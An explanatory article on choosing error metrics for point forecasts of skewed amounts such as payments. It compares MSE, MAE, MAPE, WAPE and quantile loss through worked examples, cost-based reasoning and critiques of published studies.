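# Choosing an error metric for point forecasts when large values matter

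## Point forecasts and the common error metrics

A point forecast is a single number predicted for a quantity that is not yet known, such as a shop's sales next week, the price a used laptop will fetch or the size of a customer's next payment. The error is the forecast minus the actual value. An error metric is a formula that turns many errors into one score. Companies and researchers use the score to track whether a forecasting method is improving and to choose between methods. The most common metrics are mean squared error, mean absolute error and two kinds of percentage error. All are easy to compute, but they can rank the same two models differently, especially when a few values are far larger than the rest.

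### From a range of outcomes to one number

A full forecast of an uncertain quantity, called a predictive distribution, gives every possible outcome a probability. *Choice under uncertainty*, a textbook chapter by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, uses the example of a product with a forecast demand of 500 units and past errors with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. If the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), demand has about a 38% chance of falling between 490 and 510 units and a 95% chance of falling between 460.8 and 539.2.

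A forecaster who reports one number has to choose a feature of the distribution. The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Quantiles extend this idea to other probabilities. The outcome has a 90% chance of falling below the 90% quantile, and the median is the 50% quantile. In the example of the 500 units, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are 460.8 and 539.2, and the mean and median are both 500 because the bell curve is symmetric.

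The mean, median and upper quantiles of a skewed distribution can differ widely. Suppose a customer's next order will be 1,000 with probability 90% and 20,000 with probability 10%. The mean is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,900, an amount the customer will never order. The median is 1,000 and the 95% quantile is 20,000. A forecaster who holds this belief could report any of the three as a point forecast. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, objects to the common habit of asking for "a forecast" without saying which feature of the distribution is wanted and then scoring it with whichever metric is at hand, since different metrics favour different features.

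Gneiting argues that forecasts should be probabilistic, and attributes the continued use of point forecasts to decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. Most firms use single numbers, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, which distinguishes a forecast from the decisions based on it. For example, a firm that forecasts sales of 100,000 units might set its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and order 120,000 from the manufacturer in case demand is high. The chapter therefore rejects the common defence that firms need single-number forecasts because someone must eventually load a container with a definite volume or hire a definite number of people.

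### Why a few large values hold much of the total

Amounts of money usually have a skewed distribution rather than a bell curve. Payments and orders cannot be smaller than zero, most are modest, and there is little to limit how large they can get. Records also tend to mix parties of very different sizes, which stretches the upper tail further.

British payments are an extreme case. In the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*, the mean payment through CHAPS, the country's high-value payment system, is £1.7 million, more than 360 times the median of £4,668. This is partly because payments by financial institutions make up 24% of CHAPS payments but 73% of their value. Payment systems also differ sharply. The *Annual Summary of Payment Statistics 2025* (2026) lists 158,000 non-wholesale CHAPS payments on an average day, worth £99.4 billion. Bacs, which carries direct debits and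 direct credits, handled 27.1 million payments a day, worth £23.9 billion.

Consumer spending is also skewed, but less than the popular "80/20 rule" suggests. In *Marketing's 60/20 Pareto Law*, Sharp, Romaniuk and Graham (2019) conclude that the heaviest fifth of a brand's buyers generally bring in not much more than half of its sales. The share depends on the period measured. In one study they list, of 22 European grocery categories, the top fifth accounted for about 40% of a brand's sales over a quarter, 50% over a year and 60% over five years. In another, based on card spending at listed companies outside packaged goods, the share was 67% over two years. The importance of large values therefore varies considerably between businesses, and a firm can check its own by sorting its transactions by size and adding up the largest.

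### The formulas, their units and what happens at zero

Write y for the actual value and f for the forecast. The error is f − y, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. Many statisticians subtract the other way round, which makes no difference to any of the metrics below. Averaging the raw errors would not measure accuracy, because an error of +2 and an error of −2 average to zero. Each metric therefore removes the sign first, either by squaring the error or by taking its absolute value, written |f − y|. With n cases, and Σ meaning "add up over all cases":

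- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) × Σ (f − y)²
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) × Σ |f − y|
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (1/n) × Σ (|f − y| / y), for positive actuals
- Weighted absolute percentage error: WAPE = Σ |f − y| / Σ |y|

MAE is the easiest to understand because it is the average size of the errors, in the same units as the data. If the data are in dollars, MSE is in squared dollars, which are hard to interpret. RMSE, its square root, is in dollars again. MSE and RMSE rank models in the same order because a larger MSE always has a larger square root.

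Squaring also lets one large error outweigh many small ones. The textbook chapter *Error measures*, by the same three authors, has an example with ten months of demand alternating between 10 and 12. One forecast is a constant 11, and the other follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low. The zigzag forecast is better on both metrics, with an MAE of 0.5 against 1 and an MSE of 0.25 against 1. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but it now has the higher MSE, 11.25 against 9.

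MSE, RMSE and MAE don't show whether an error is large relative to the quantity being forecast. An MAE of 15 is excellent if demand averages 2,000 and poor if it averages 30. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that these metrics also change when the data are converted into another currency. MAPE and WAPE avoid both problems because they are pure ratios. MAPE divides each error by its own actual and then averages the percentages, whereas WAPE divides the sum of the errors by the sum of the actuals. WAPE equals MAE divided by the average size of the actuals, so WAPE and MAE rank models identically on any one set of cases. WAPE is called "weighted" because, when the actuals are positive, it is an average of the individual percentage errors weighted in proportion to the actuals.

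Actual values of zero cause no trouble for MSE, RMSE or MAE, but they make MAPE unusable. If the actual is zero and the forecast is not, the percentage error is infinite, and if both are zero it is undefined. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, stress that this happens with ordinary data, such as monthly sales of a lubricant that nobody buys in some months. Some software leaves out the zero cases. *Error measures* calls this a poor fix, because forecasts of 100 and 1,000 then count the same when nothing sells. Actuals close to zero cause nearly as much trouble. A forecast of 11 for an actual of 1 is a 1,000% error, and a few errors like this can dominate the average. WAPE fails only if every actual in the set is zero. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even this is not so rare when a forecast covers a few periods of a product that seldom sells.

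WMAPE, wMAPE and "normalised deviation" usually mean the same thing as WAPE, but similar names can refer to different metrics. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) uses "W-MAPE" for winsorised MAPE, which is an ordinary MAPE computed after capping the percentage errors at their 10th and 90th percentiles. It is therefore safer to check the formulas before comparing published scores.

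### Who has used which metric

Academics and businesses have historically preferred different metrics. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and found 208 papers that summarised forecast performance with an average score. Squared error appeared in 177 of them, absolute error in 51 and absolute percentage error in 17, with some papers using more than one. More than half of the papers (109) came from the four meteorology journals, and 98 of those used squared error.

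Gneiting compiled four surveys of the error metrics that businesses use. In the earliest, from 1982, 27% of respondents used squared error, 19% absolute error and 9% absolute percentage error. By 1995 the order had reversed, with percentage error at 52%, absolute error at 25% and squared error at 10%. In the 2006 and 2007 surveys, percentage error was at 45% and 44%, and squared error was below 10%. Gneiting suggests that percentage errors became popular because business forecasts mostly concern demand, sales and costs, which are never negative. Textbooks probably also contributed, since most of them recommended MAPE, according to Hyndman and Koehler.

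These numbers are rough. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, gives 34%, 18% and 15% for the same 1982 survey, and cautions that the four surveys differed in their target groups and in whether respondents could name several metrics. The figures also don't cover WAPE. The consultancy Demand Planning LLC reported in an undated newsletter that 52% of respondents to its own survey used WAPE, but they were volunteers in supply-chain and planning jobs.

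Recent papers still differ in the metrics they use. The study of second-hand electronics prices selects its models on MAPE, partly because business people easily understand percentages, but also reports RMSE because a large error on an expensive item is costly. *ReasonCast* (2026), on demand forecasting, relies mainly on WAPE, which it calls WMAPE, because this metric puts more emphasis on high-volume observations. *Learning Temporal Dynamics with Derivative Representations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports MSE and MAE, as is usual in machine-learning research.

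### Ten transactions and three models

A small example shows how much the metrics can differ. A company has ten transactions, nine of 1,000 and one of 20,000. The large one makes up 69% of the 29,000 total. Model A forecasts 950 for each small transaction and 16,000 for the large one. Model B forecasts 600 and 19,000, and model C forecasts 800 and 18,500.

Model A misses each small transaction by 50 and the large one by 4,000, so its absolute errors add up to 9 × 50 + 4,000 = 4,450. Dividing by ten gives an MAE of 445, and dividing by the actual total of 29,000 gives a WAPE of 15.3%. For MAPE, each small miss is 5% of its actual and the large miss is 20%, so the average is (9 × 5% + 20%) / 10 = 6.5%. The squared errors are 2,500 for each small transaction and 16,000,000 for the large one, which sum to 16,022,500 and give an MSE of 1,602,250. The table's values for the other two models come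 from the same arithmetic.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each transaction of 1,000 | 950 | 600 | 800 | A |
| Forecast for the transaction of 20,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 18,500 | B |
| MAPE | 6.5% | 36.5% | 18.75% | A |
| MAE | 445 | 460 | 330 | C |
| WAPE | 15.3% | 15.9% | 11.4% | C |
| MSE | 1,602,250 | 244,000 | 261,000 | B |
| RMSE | 1,266 | 494 | 511 | B |

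Model A has the lowest MAPE of the three models but by far the highest MSE. Model B has the lowest MSE and the highest MAPE. Model C has the lowest MAE and WAPE, although its forecast is not the closest for any single transaction.

In the WAPE row, B ranks last even though it comes closest on the large transaction, missing it by 1,000, compared with 1,500 for C and 4,000 for A. This is surprising because a company that cares about its large transactions might well pick WAPE, whose name suggests that it weights errors by size.

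## Working out what a forecast error costs

WAPE ranks model B last. To judge whether that ranking is right, the company has to work out what its forecast errors cost, which depends on how it uses the forecasts. Compared with model C, model B is 500 closer on the large transaction and 200 further off on each of the nine small ones. If every unit of error costs the same, C is the better model and the WAPE ranking is right. If C's extra error of 500 on the large transaction costs more than B's extra 1,800 across the small ones, B is better.

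### From a decision to a cost curve

The first step is to name the decision that uses the forecast, such as how much cash to hold overnight or which payments to send for manual review. If a different forecast would not change the decision, the errors cost nothing and any metric will do.

The second step is to write down the loss from each combination of forecast and actual value. Gneiting takes this idea from decision theory, in which a loss function gives the loss from each action under each outcome, and the best action has the lowest expected loss. In point forecasting, the action is the forecast. A small grid is enough to start with. It has a few forecasts along the top, a few actual values down the side and a loss in every cell. Gneiting notes that the best forecast stays the same if we add an amount to the losses that depends only on the actual value, or multiply all the losses by a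 positive constant. A treasurer can therefore leave out the payment itself, which is due whatever the forecast was, and needs only the relative sizes of the other costs.

Few people can fill in such a grid from memory, but most can answer three questions about it:

1. Does an error of 200 cost twice as much as an error of 100, or more than twice?
2. Does a forecast that is 100 too high cost as much as one that is 100 too low?
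3. How much more does a 10% miss cost on a transaction of 20,000 than on one of 1,000?

The first two answers give the shape of the curve of cost against error. Proportional costs make a V with straight arms, accelerating costs make a U, and costs that differ by direction make one arm steeper than the other. The third answer shows whether the same curve applies to transactions of every size. A 10% miss is 2,000 on the large transaction and 100 on the small one. If cost is proportional to the units missed, the large miss costs 20 times as much, and if cost grows with the square of the miss, it costs 400 times as much. A user who says that both misses cost the same is thinking in percentages. Asking for amounts of money is better than asking how important the large transactions are, because a user could answer "very important" whether the large miss costs 20 or 400 times as much.

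### The main shapes and their metrics

| How the cost behaves | Matching metric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the units missed, in both directions | MAE | Trading away the difference at a fixed fee per unit |
| Rises faster than the miss | MSE | Covering small gaps from spare capacity and large ones by emergency measures |
| Proportional, but different for shortfall and surplus | Quantile loss | Holding cash or stock |
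| Relative to the item's own value | Percentage or log error | Price quotes that must be right to within a few percent |
| Arises only on the wrong side of a threshold | Cost of missed cases plus cost of false alarms | Manual review of payments above 5,000 |

MSE assumes that doubling the error quadruples the cost, so it fits fewer costs than its place in the table suggests. Suppose a firm pays 1 per unit for the first 1,000 units it is short and 3 per unit beyond that. A shortfall of 1,000 costs 1,000 and a shortfall of 2,000 costs 4,000, exactly as squaring implies. But a shortfall of 10,000 costs 28,000, whereas squaring implies 100,000. A firm that knows its costs this well can average them directly instead of using a standard metric. If costs grow faster than the error and also depend on its direction, a closer standard choice is asymmetric squared error, which weights the squared error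 differently when the forecast is too high than when it is too low.

Percentage error and log error, |ln f − ln y|, differ when errors are large. If the actual value is 1,000, a forecast of 2,000 has a percentage error of 100% and a forecast of 500 has a percentage error of 50%, but both have a log error of 0.69. Log error therefore suits decisions in which forecasting double the actual value is as bad as forecasting half of it.

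When the cost of an error depends on whether the forecast falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the size of the error can be almost irrelevant. Suppose a company reviews every payment that it expects to exceed 5,000. A forecast of 20,000 for a payment of 50,000 does no harm, because the payment is still reviewed. A forecast of 4,900 for a payment of 5,100 means that nobody reviews it, yet this forecast scores far better on both MAE and MSE. A more suitable score would add up the cost of every large payment missed and every needless review. A firm whose threshold varies can average that score over many thresholds.

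A related loss function is zero for errors within a certain band and a fixed positive amount for all errors outside it. Gneiting cites survival analysts who would accept a prediction of two months as reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months.

### How much cash to hold for large payments

A company treasury that keeps cash for large payments can hold too little or too much. According to *Empirical analysis of daily cash flow time series* (2016), a balance that is too low forces the company to sell securities, and one that is too high earns no interest. Suppose that each missing unit of cash costs 4 and each idle unit costs 1. The treasurer expects tomorrow's payments to total 1,000 with probability 40%, 2,000 with probability 30%, 5,000 with probability 15% and 10,000 with probability 15%.

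The treasurer can find the best amount by comparing the average saving and average cost of holding one more unit of cash. The extra unit saves 4 if payments exceed the current holding and costs 1 if they do not. At a holding of 2,000, payments exceed the holding with probability 30%, so the extra unit saves 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average and costs 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, and the treasurer should add it. Just above 5,000, the probability has fallen to 15%, so the average saving is 0.6 and the average cost is 0.85. The treasurer should therefore stop at 5,000.

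The same argument works for any distribution. Let p be the probability that payments stay within the holding. Another unit is worth adding as long as 4 × (1 − p) is greater than p, or equivalently, p is below 0.8. The treasury should therefore hold the 80% quantile. For other costs, the right quantile is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two costs. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to choose how many newspapers to stock. It dates back to an 1888 paper in which the economist Francis Edgeworth asked how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

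The table compares the 80% quantile with three other amounts that the treasurer might report as the forecast and hold.

| Cash held | Expected cost | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (median) | 7,000 | 2,050 | 11.35 million |
| 3,250 (mean) | 6,375 | 2,550 | 9.79 million |
| 5,000 (80% quantile) | 5,500 | 3,250 | 12.85 million |
| 10,000 (largest possible payment total) | 6,750 | 6,750 | 55.35 million |

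For any distribution, MAE is lowest when the forecast is the median, and MSE is lowest when it is the mean. A treasurer who followed MAE would pay 27% more than necessary, compared with 16% more than necessary for one who followed MSE. MSE does better here because the rare large payments raise the mean. But the mean depends only on the distribution, so it would still be 3,250 if a missing unit cost 40 instead of 4.

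The metric that matches the treasury's costs is quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. For the quantile at level α, the loss is:

- α × (y − f) if the forecast is too low
- (1 − α) × (f − y) if the forecast is too high

With α = 0.8, each missing unit adds 0.8 to the quantile loss and each idle unit adds 0.2. These are the treasury's costs divided by five, so average quantile loss ranks forecasts in the same order as average cost. With α = 0.5, quantile loss is half the absolute error, so it ranks models in the same order as MAE.

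All this assumes that the treasury holds the forecast amount. If the treasurer instead receives a forecast of the mean and adds a safety margin, scoring that forecast with quantile loss would build in the margin twice. The company could still apply quantile loss to the final holding.

Real costs may be less lopsided than 4 to 1. *Empowering cash managers to achieve cost savings by improving predictive accuracy* (Salas-Molina, Martin and colleagues, 2016), a study of two Spanish textile companies, puts the cost of a negative balance at around 30% and the return lost on idle cash at 10% to 20% a year. If both are annual rates, and ignoring transfer fees of €1 to €5, the best holding lies between the 60% and 75% quantiles.

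### Do the published reasons fit the metrics?

Many papers give a business reason for their metric. Four of them show how easily the reason and the metric can come apart.

In *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) prefer linear metrics such as MAE to quadratic ones such as RMSE, because in most electricity trading, they argue, costs and profits depend linearly on the price and on the forecast error. This is a good argument against squaring, but costs can depend linearly on the price without depending linearly on the forecast error. A factory that needs 10 megawatt-hours tomorrow whatever the price has a bill proportional to the price, and a wrong forecast doesn't change that bill. The forecast matters only if it changes when or how much the factory buys. A battery owner who buys in the cheapest hour and sells in the most expensive loses nothing from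 a forecast that is €50 too high in every hour, because the forecast still identifies the same two hours. MAE fits users who lose a fixed amount for each euro of error in either direction, for instance because they have signed a contract at the forecast price. Lago and colleagues do not show that most users are in this position.

In *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning*, Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms (2024) forecast demand for Stuart, a European delivery platform that uses the forecasts to set couriers' pay. They chose WAPE partly because it prioritises busy periods, which it does compared with MAPE. If an area has 100 orders in one half-hour and 10 in another, and both forecasts are 10% too low, MAPE counts the two misses equally, while WAPE counts ten missed orders against one. But WAPE, like MAE, gives each missed order the same weight at the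 dinner peak as on a quiet afternoon, so it leaves out any extra cost per order of running short of couriers at the peak.

The metric gives more weight to busy periods within an area, but the fit is worse across areas. Rombouts and colleagues compute WAPE for each delivery area, dividing the area's errors by its own demand, and then average the results. Westminster has about 5% of the volume of Romford, London's busiest area, so one missed order in Westminster adds about 20 times as much to the overall score as one in Romford.

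The clearest mismatch is in *Fashion Retail* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which forecasts sales of new items for the Indian online shop Myntra. They write that a unit of over-forecast generally costs much more than a unit of missed sales, because fashion companies order long in advance and in large lots. Yet they use WAPE (which they call wMAPE), a symmetric metric. For actual sales of 10, forecasts of 5 and 15 both add 5 to the total error. They correctly point out that under-forecasts can never push the metric above 100%, while over-forecasts can push it arbitrarily high. But this is only because a forecast cannot go below zero, and it makes no difference until a forecast is more than twice the actual. If a surplus unit costs three times as much as a missed sale, the company should order the 25% quantile and score its forecasts with quantile loss at that level.

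Elsewhere in the same paper, Singh and colleagues use a metric that better fits their reason for choosing it. Myntra's buyers have limited budgets and must order minimum quantities, so they may not order an item with a low forecast at all. At that stage, the forecasts need to put the items in the right order. The paper therefore also reports Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree.

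*Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* concerns a subscription business that rents out phones and laptops. The paper reports RMSE because large errors on expensive items are costly, but that is a reason to measure errors in money, which MAE also does. If the company overestimates a laptop's resale value by 600 zloty, it loses 600 zloty, the same as it would lose from two overestimates of 300. RMSE would be right only if the single large loss were twice as harmful as the two smaller ones together, for example because it strained the company's cash. The paper's choice of MAPE as the main metric has some support, because pricing counts as safe under the company's risk rules when errors are spread evenly below 5% of the price.

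The paper also requires its metrics to capture the direction of errors separately, because overestimates cause losses for the company while underestimates make the service less attractive to customers. None of its seven metrics keeps the sign of the error, though comparing MAPE with symmetric MAPE gives some indication of it. MAPE penalises over-forecasting more than under-forecasting, although the paper states the reverse. The percentage error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100%, and Gneiting warns that MAPE tends to encourage severe under-forecasts. Underestimates are the financially safer error for this company, and quantile loss would let it choose how heavily to penalise overestimates relative to underestimates.

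### When the costs are unknown or differ between users

Few firms know the costs of their forecast errors well enough to base a metric on them. The cost of a missed sale includes customers who never come back, and nobody records them. One forecast may also serve both a treasurer who fears a shortfall and a sales director who fears an unsold surplus. Using MAE instead still involves an assumption about costs. A firm that uses it to choose its cash holding assumes that a missing unit of cash costs as much as an idle one, even though it may know that the costs differ.

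Rough cost estimates are often enough. In the treasury example, 5,000 is the best holding for any cost ratio between about 2.4 and 5.6, so the treasurer does not need to know that the ratio is exactly 4. To compare models in the same way, the firm scores each one at the lowest and highest plausible ratios and a few in between. If the same model scores best at every ratio, the firm does not need the exact cost; otherwise, it knows which cost to investigate.

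Salas-Molina and colleagues bracketed their costs in this way, trying 15 combinations of holding costs and transfer fees and then varying the shortage cost between 10% and 40%. Compared with always forecasting the mean, their best forecasting model cut one company's average daily cost by 72% in the main scenarios and by 71% when the shortage cost varied, assuming a medium tolerance for risk. With a low tolerance, the corresponding savings were 64% and 54%. The model therefore remained worthwhile under every set of costs. However, a constant forecast is easy to beat, and the ranking of two good models could well change with the costs. The study also capped cash flows at five standard deviations, so it provides little evidence about the very largest payments.

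When users really do have different costs, they may need different forecasts, and bracketing does not help. A forecaster with a full predictive distribution can give the treasurer the 80% quantile and the sales director the 40% quantile, and score each with its own quantile loss. Gneiting similarly recommends that forecasting competitions with several metrics let participants submit a different forecast for each target.

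Another option is to score the decisions themselves, by feeding each model's forecasts into the decision rule and adding up the money made or lost. Salas-Molina and colleagues did this with artificial forecasts, made by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the actual cash flows. Better forecasts usually saved more money. With a low tolerance for risk, though, the savings levelled off, and improving on the best existing model would have gained the company nothing, which no error metric could have shown.

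Researchers who study electricity prices increasingly evaluate forecasts this way. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) cites a review by Yardley and Petropoulos, who found that error metrics and economic measures generally disagree. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) gives a recent example from three markets. TabPFN-3 had the best statistical score for its predictive distributions in every market, but the related TabPFN-TS-3 earned more from battery trading under every version of the trading strategy.

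Trading profit is also a flawed score, because it can reward a dishonest forecast. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) examines a popular strategy in which a battery owner uses the median forecast to choose one hour for buying and one for selling. The owner then takes price limits from the quantiles and trades only if both prices fall within their limits. A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty widens the limits, so more trades go through, at a lower average profit per trade. Hirsch and Ziel show that total profit can be higher than with the true distribution.

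They also analyse better strategies that use the joint distribution of all the hourly prices. Even then, profits may be a poor way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. For example, two forecasts that lead to the same trades earn the same profit, even if one is much more accurate.

The exaggerated forecast does earn more money for a company that follows the flawed strategy. But the company would do better to fix the strategy than to select forecasters who compensate for its flaws, because a forecast tuned to one decision rule can fail when that rule changes. Profits are most useful as a check on a metric that the company has already matched to its costs. If profits and the metric conflict, either the cost curve or the decision rule probably needs correcting.

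## Which forecast each metric rewards

As in the treasury example, the median minimizes expected absolute error and the mean minimizes expected squared error. The company's choice of metric therefore determines which feature of the distribution a good forecaster will report, even if the company didn't intend it to.

The customer in the earlier example will pay 1,000 with probability 90% and 20,000 with probability 10%, so the mean payment is 2,900 and the median is 1,000.

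### Squared error is lowest at the mean

Call the mean of the possible outcomes m. The error f − y is the sum of f − m and m − y, so its square is

(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average each term over the possible outcomes. The first term does not involve y, so it stays as it is. In the middle term, m − y averages to zero, because m is the mean. The last term averages to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. This leaves

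expected squared error = (f − m)² + variance

The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so expected squared error is lowest when f = m. For the customer, the variance is 0.9 × 1,900² + 0.1 × 17,100² = 32.49 million. A forecast of 1,000 is 1,900 away from the mean, which adds 1,900² = 3.61 million to the expected squared error.

### Absolute error is lowest at the median

The treasurer's argument also applies here, with equal costs for a missing and an idle unit. Raising the forecast by one unit reduces the expected cost as long as the outcome is more likely than not to be above the forecast, so the expected cost is lowest at the median. StatProofBook, an online collection of proofs, derives the same result with calculus.

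Raising the forecast from 1,000 by one unit reduces the absolute error with probability 10% and increases it with probability 90%, so 1,000 is the best forecast under MAE regardless of the size of the large payment. If that payment were 2 million instead of 20,000, the best forecast under MSE would rise to 200,900.

When there are many cases, one customer's payment hardly changes the total that WAPE divides by, so WAPE also favours the median. It behaves differently in very small sets, and for a single case it is the same as the percentage error.

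### Percentage error favours a lower number still

Under MAPE, a unit of error counts for 1/1,000 when the customer makes the small payment and 1/20,000 when the customer makes the large one. Each unit added to the forecast above 1,000 therefore adds 0.9/1,000 to the expected percentage error and subtracts 0.1/20,000. The increase is 180 times the reduction, compared with 9 times under MAE.

Under MAPE, the best forecast is again a median, but of a distribution in which each outcome's probability has been divided by the outcome itself and the results rescaled to add up to one. This gives small outcomes more weight, so the forecast can never be higher than the ordinary median. For this customer, both medians are 1,000. The best forecast under MAE would jump to 20,000 if the probability of the large payment rose above 50%, but under MAPE that probability would have to exceed 95%.

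| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.10 million | 1,900 | 9.5% |
| 2,900 | 32.49 million | 3,420 | 180% |
| 20,000 | 324.90 million | 17,100 | 1,710% |

Suppose a company has 100 such customers and ten of them make the large payment, so that all payments total 290,000. A model that forecasts 2,900 for everyone gets the total exactly right but has a WAPE of 118%. Forecasting 1,000 for everyone lowers the WAPE to 66%, although the forecast total is then about two thirds too low. Forecasting zero for everyone gives a WAPE of 100%, which is also lower than 118%.

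The metrics conflict because nobody can tell in advance which customers will make the large payment. A model that could identify them would score better on every metric. The conflict therefore depends on the skew of the predictive distribution for each case, not on the skew of the data as a whole. If a company has many small customers and a few huge ones, but can predict each customer's payment to within a symmetric margin, the mean and median of each predictive distribution coincide, and the same forecast minimises both expected MAE and expected MSE.

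### A lognormal payment

Few payments have only two possible values. A common model for skewed amounts is the lognormal distribution, where the amount's logarithm follows a bell curve. If a payment has a median of 100 and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, it has about a 68% chance of falling between 37 and 272.

The best forecast is the median, 100, under MAE and the mean under MSE. The mean of a lognormal amount is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 1, this gives 100 × e^0.5 = 164.9. For MAPE, Gneiting shows that the best forecast is the median of a distribution whose density is proportional to the original density divided by y. On the logarithmic scale, dividing by y lowers the mean of the normal distribution by σ² and leaves its variance unchanged. The best forecast is therefore 100 × e^(−1) = 36.8, which the payment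 has an 84% chance of exceeding.

The table gives the expected score of each forecast.

| Forecast | Best under | MAPE | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8 | MAPE | 68% | 132 | 251 |
| 100 | MAE | 113% | 113 | 226 |
| 164.9 | MSE | 197% | 126 | 216 |

The metrics differ in how much they increase when a forecaster reports the wrong feature of the distribution. Reporting the mean nearly triples the MAPE and raises the MAE by 12%. Reporting the median raises the RMSE by only 4%, because most of the RMSE comes from variance that no forecast can remove. Very different forecasts can therefore have similar RMSEs.

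How far apart the three forecasts are depends on how uncertain the payment is:

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Best under MAPE | Best under MAE | Best under MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.1 | 100 | 102.0 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 100 | 113.3 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 100 | 164.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 100 | 738.9 |

If a company can usually predict a payment to within about 20%, the choice of metric hardly changes the best forecast. But if the payment is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the best forecast under MSE is about 400 times the best forecast under MAPE.

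### Consistent metrics

A metric is consistent for a target, such as the mean, if reporting the target always gives the lowest expected score. If S(f, y) is the error score for forecast f and outcome y, and t is the target value of the predictive distribution, then E[S(t, y)] ≤ E[S(f, y)] must hold for every forecast f and every distribution the forecaster might believe in. The metric is strictly consistent if no other forecast ties with the target. This stricter condition rules out useless metrics that are consistent only because they give every forecast the same score.

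scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the user guide of a popular machine-learning library, lists strictly consistent metrics for the most common targets:

| Target | Strictly consistent metrics |
|---|---|
| Mean | Squared error; Poisson, gamma and Tweedie deviance |
| Median | Absolute error |
| Quantile | Quantile loss |
| Mode (the most likely value) | None for continuous amounts |

The deviances are error scores, each derived from a probability distribution. Like squared error, they have the lowest expected value when the forecast is the mean, but they give large values less weight.

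Some targets have no consistent metric. Gneiting shows this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that averages the outcomes beyond a given quantile. For example, no error metric rewards forecasters for reporting a company's average payment in the highest 5% of possible outcomes. Some popular scores also don't measure closeness to any target. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, give the example of the correlation between forecasts and actuals, which is perfect even if every forecast is twice the actual value.

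Consistency concerns expected scores, so the right forecast can still score worse than another on a small sample. In the two-outcome example, a forecast of 2,900 has a lower MSE than a forecast of 1,000 only if more than 5% of the customers make the large payment. The chance that more than 5% do is about 61% with 20 customers and about 94% with 100.

### How a pessimist beat a statistician

Gneiting showed the danger of a mismatched metric with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset's daily value. Each value was the square of a draw from a zero-centred bell curve whose variance changed from day to day. The values averaged about 1 in the long run, with many close to zero and occasional large spikes.

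Of the three original forecasters, the statistician knew each day's variance, which is also the mean of that day's value, and forecast that number. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, who knew what the statistician knew but gave the best forecast for each metric. The last column of the table is relative error, |f − y| / f, which divides by the forecast f instead of the actual value y.

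| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician, reporting the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 25.8 million % | 0.97 |
| Optimist, always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 139.6 million % | 0.87 |
| Pessimist, always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 1.4 million % | 19.24 |
| Same knowledge, best number for each metric | 5.07 | 0.86 | 100% | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knew nothing about the daily changes, beat the statistician on MAE and MAPE, and the optimist won on relative error. The statistician came first only on MSE, because the statistician reported the mean and MSE is the only one of the four metrics that rewards forecasting the mean.

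The statistician could also use this knowledge to do better under the other metrics, but only by reporting a different forecast. The median of each day's value is 0.455 times its mean, and reporting it lowers the MAE from 0.97 to 0.86, well below the pessimist's 0.96. For relative error, the best forecast is 2.366 times the mean. MAPE has no best forecast, because values near zero are so common in this simulation that a smaller positive forecast always has a lower expected percentage error. The fourth competitor reported 0.0000000001 every day and had a MAPE of 100%.

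The simulated values are more skewed than many business series, and the pessimist's lead on MAE was only about 1%. Still, a constant close to zero should not score nearly as well as a forecaster who knows the distribution perfectly. As a remedy, Gneiting proposes that the organiser either tell forecasters the metric in advance, so they can report the best number for it, or name a target and score the forecasts with a metric that is consistent for it. Held and Meyer report that MAPE remains common in influenza forecasting and call its target "nonstandard and rather exotic".

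### Why totals need means

Companies often add forecasts up, from customers to regions or from days to months. The mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts, even if the parts are correlated, but adding up medians usually doesn't give the median of the total. Suppose 100 independent customers each have about a 10% chance of paying 20,000 and otherwise pay 1,000. Their medians add up to 100,000, but the median of the total is 290,000 because the median number of large payments is ten.

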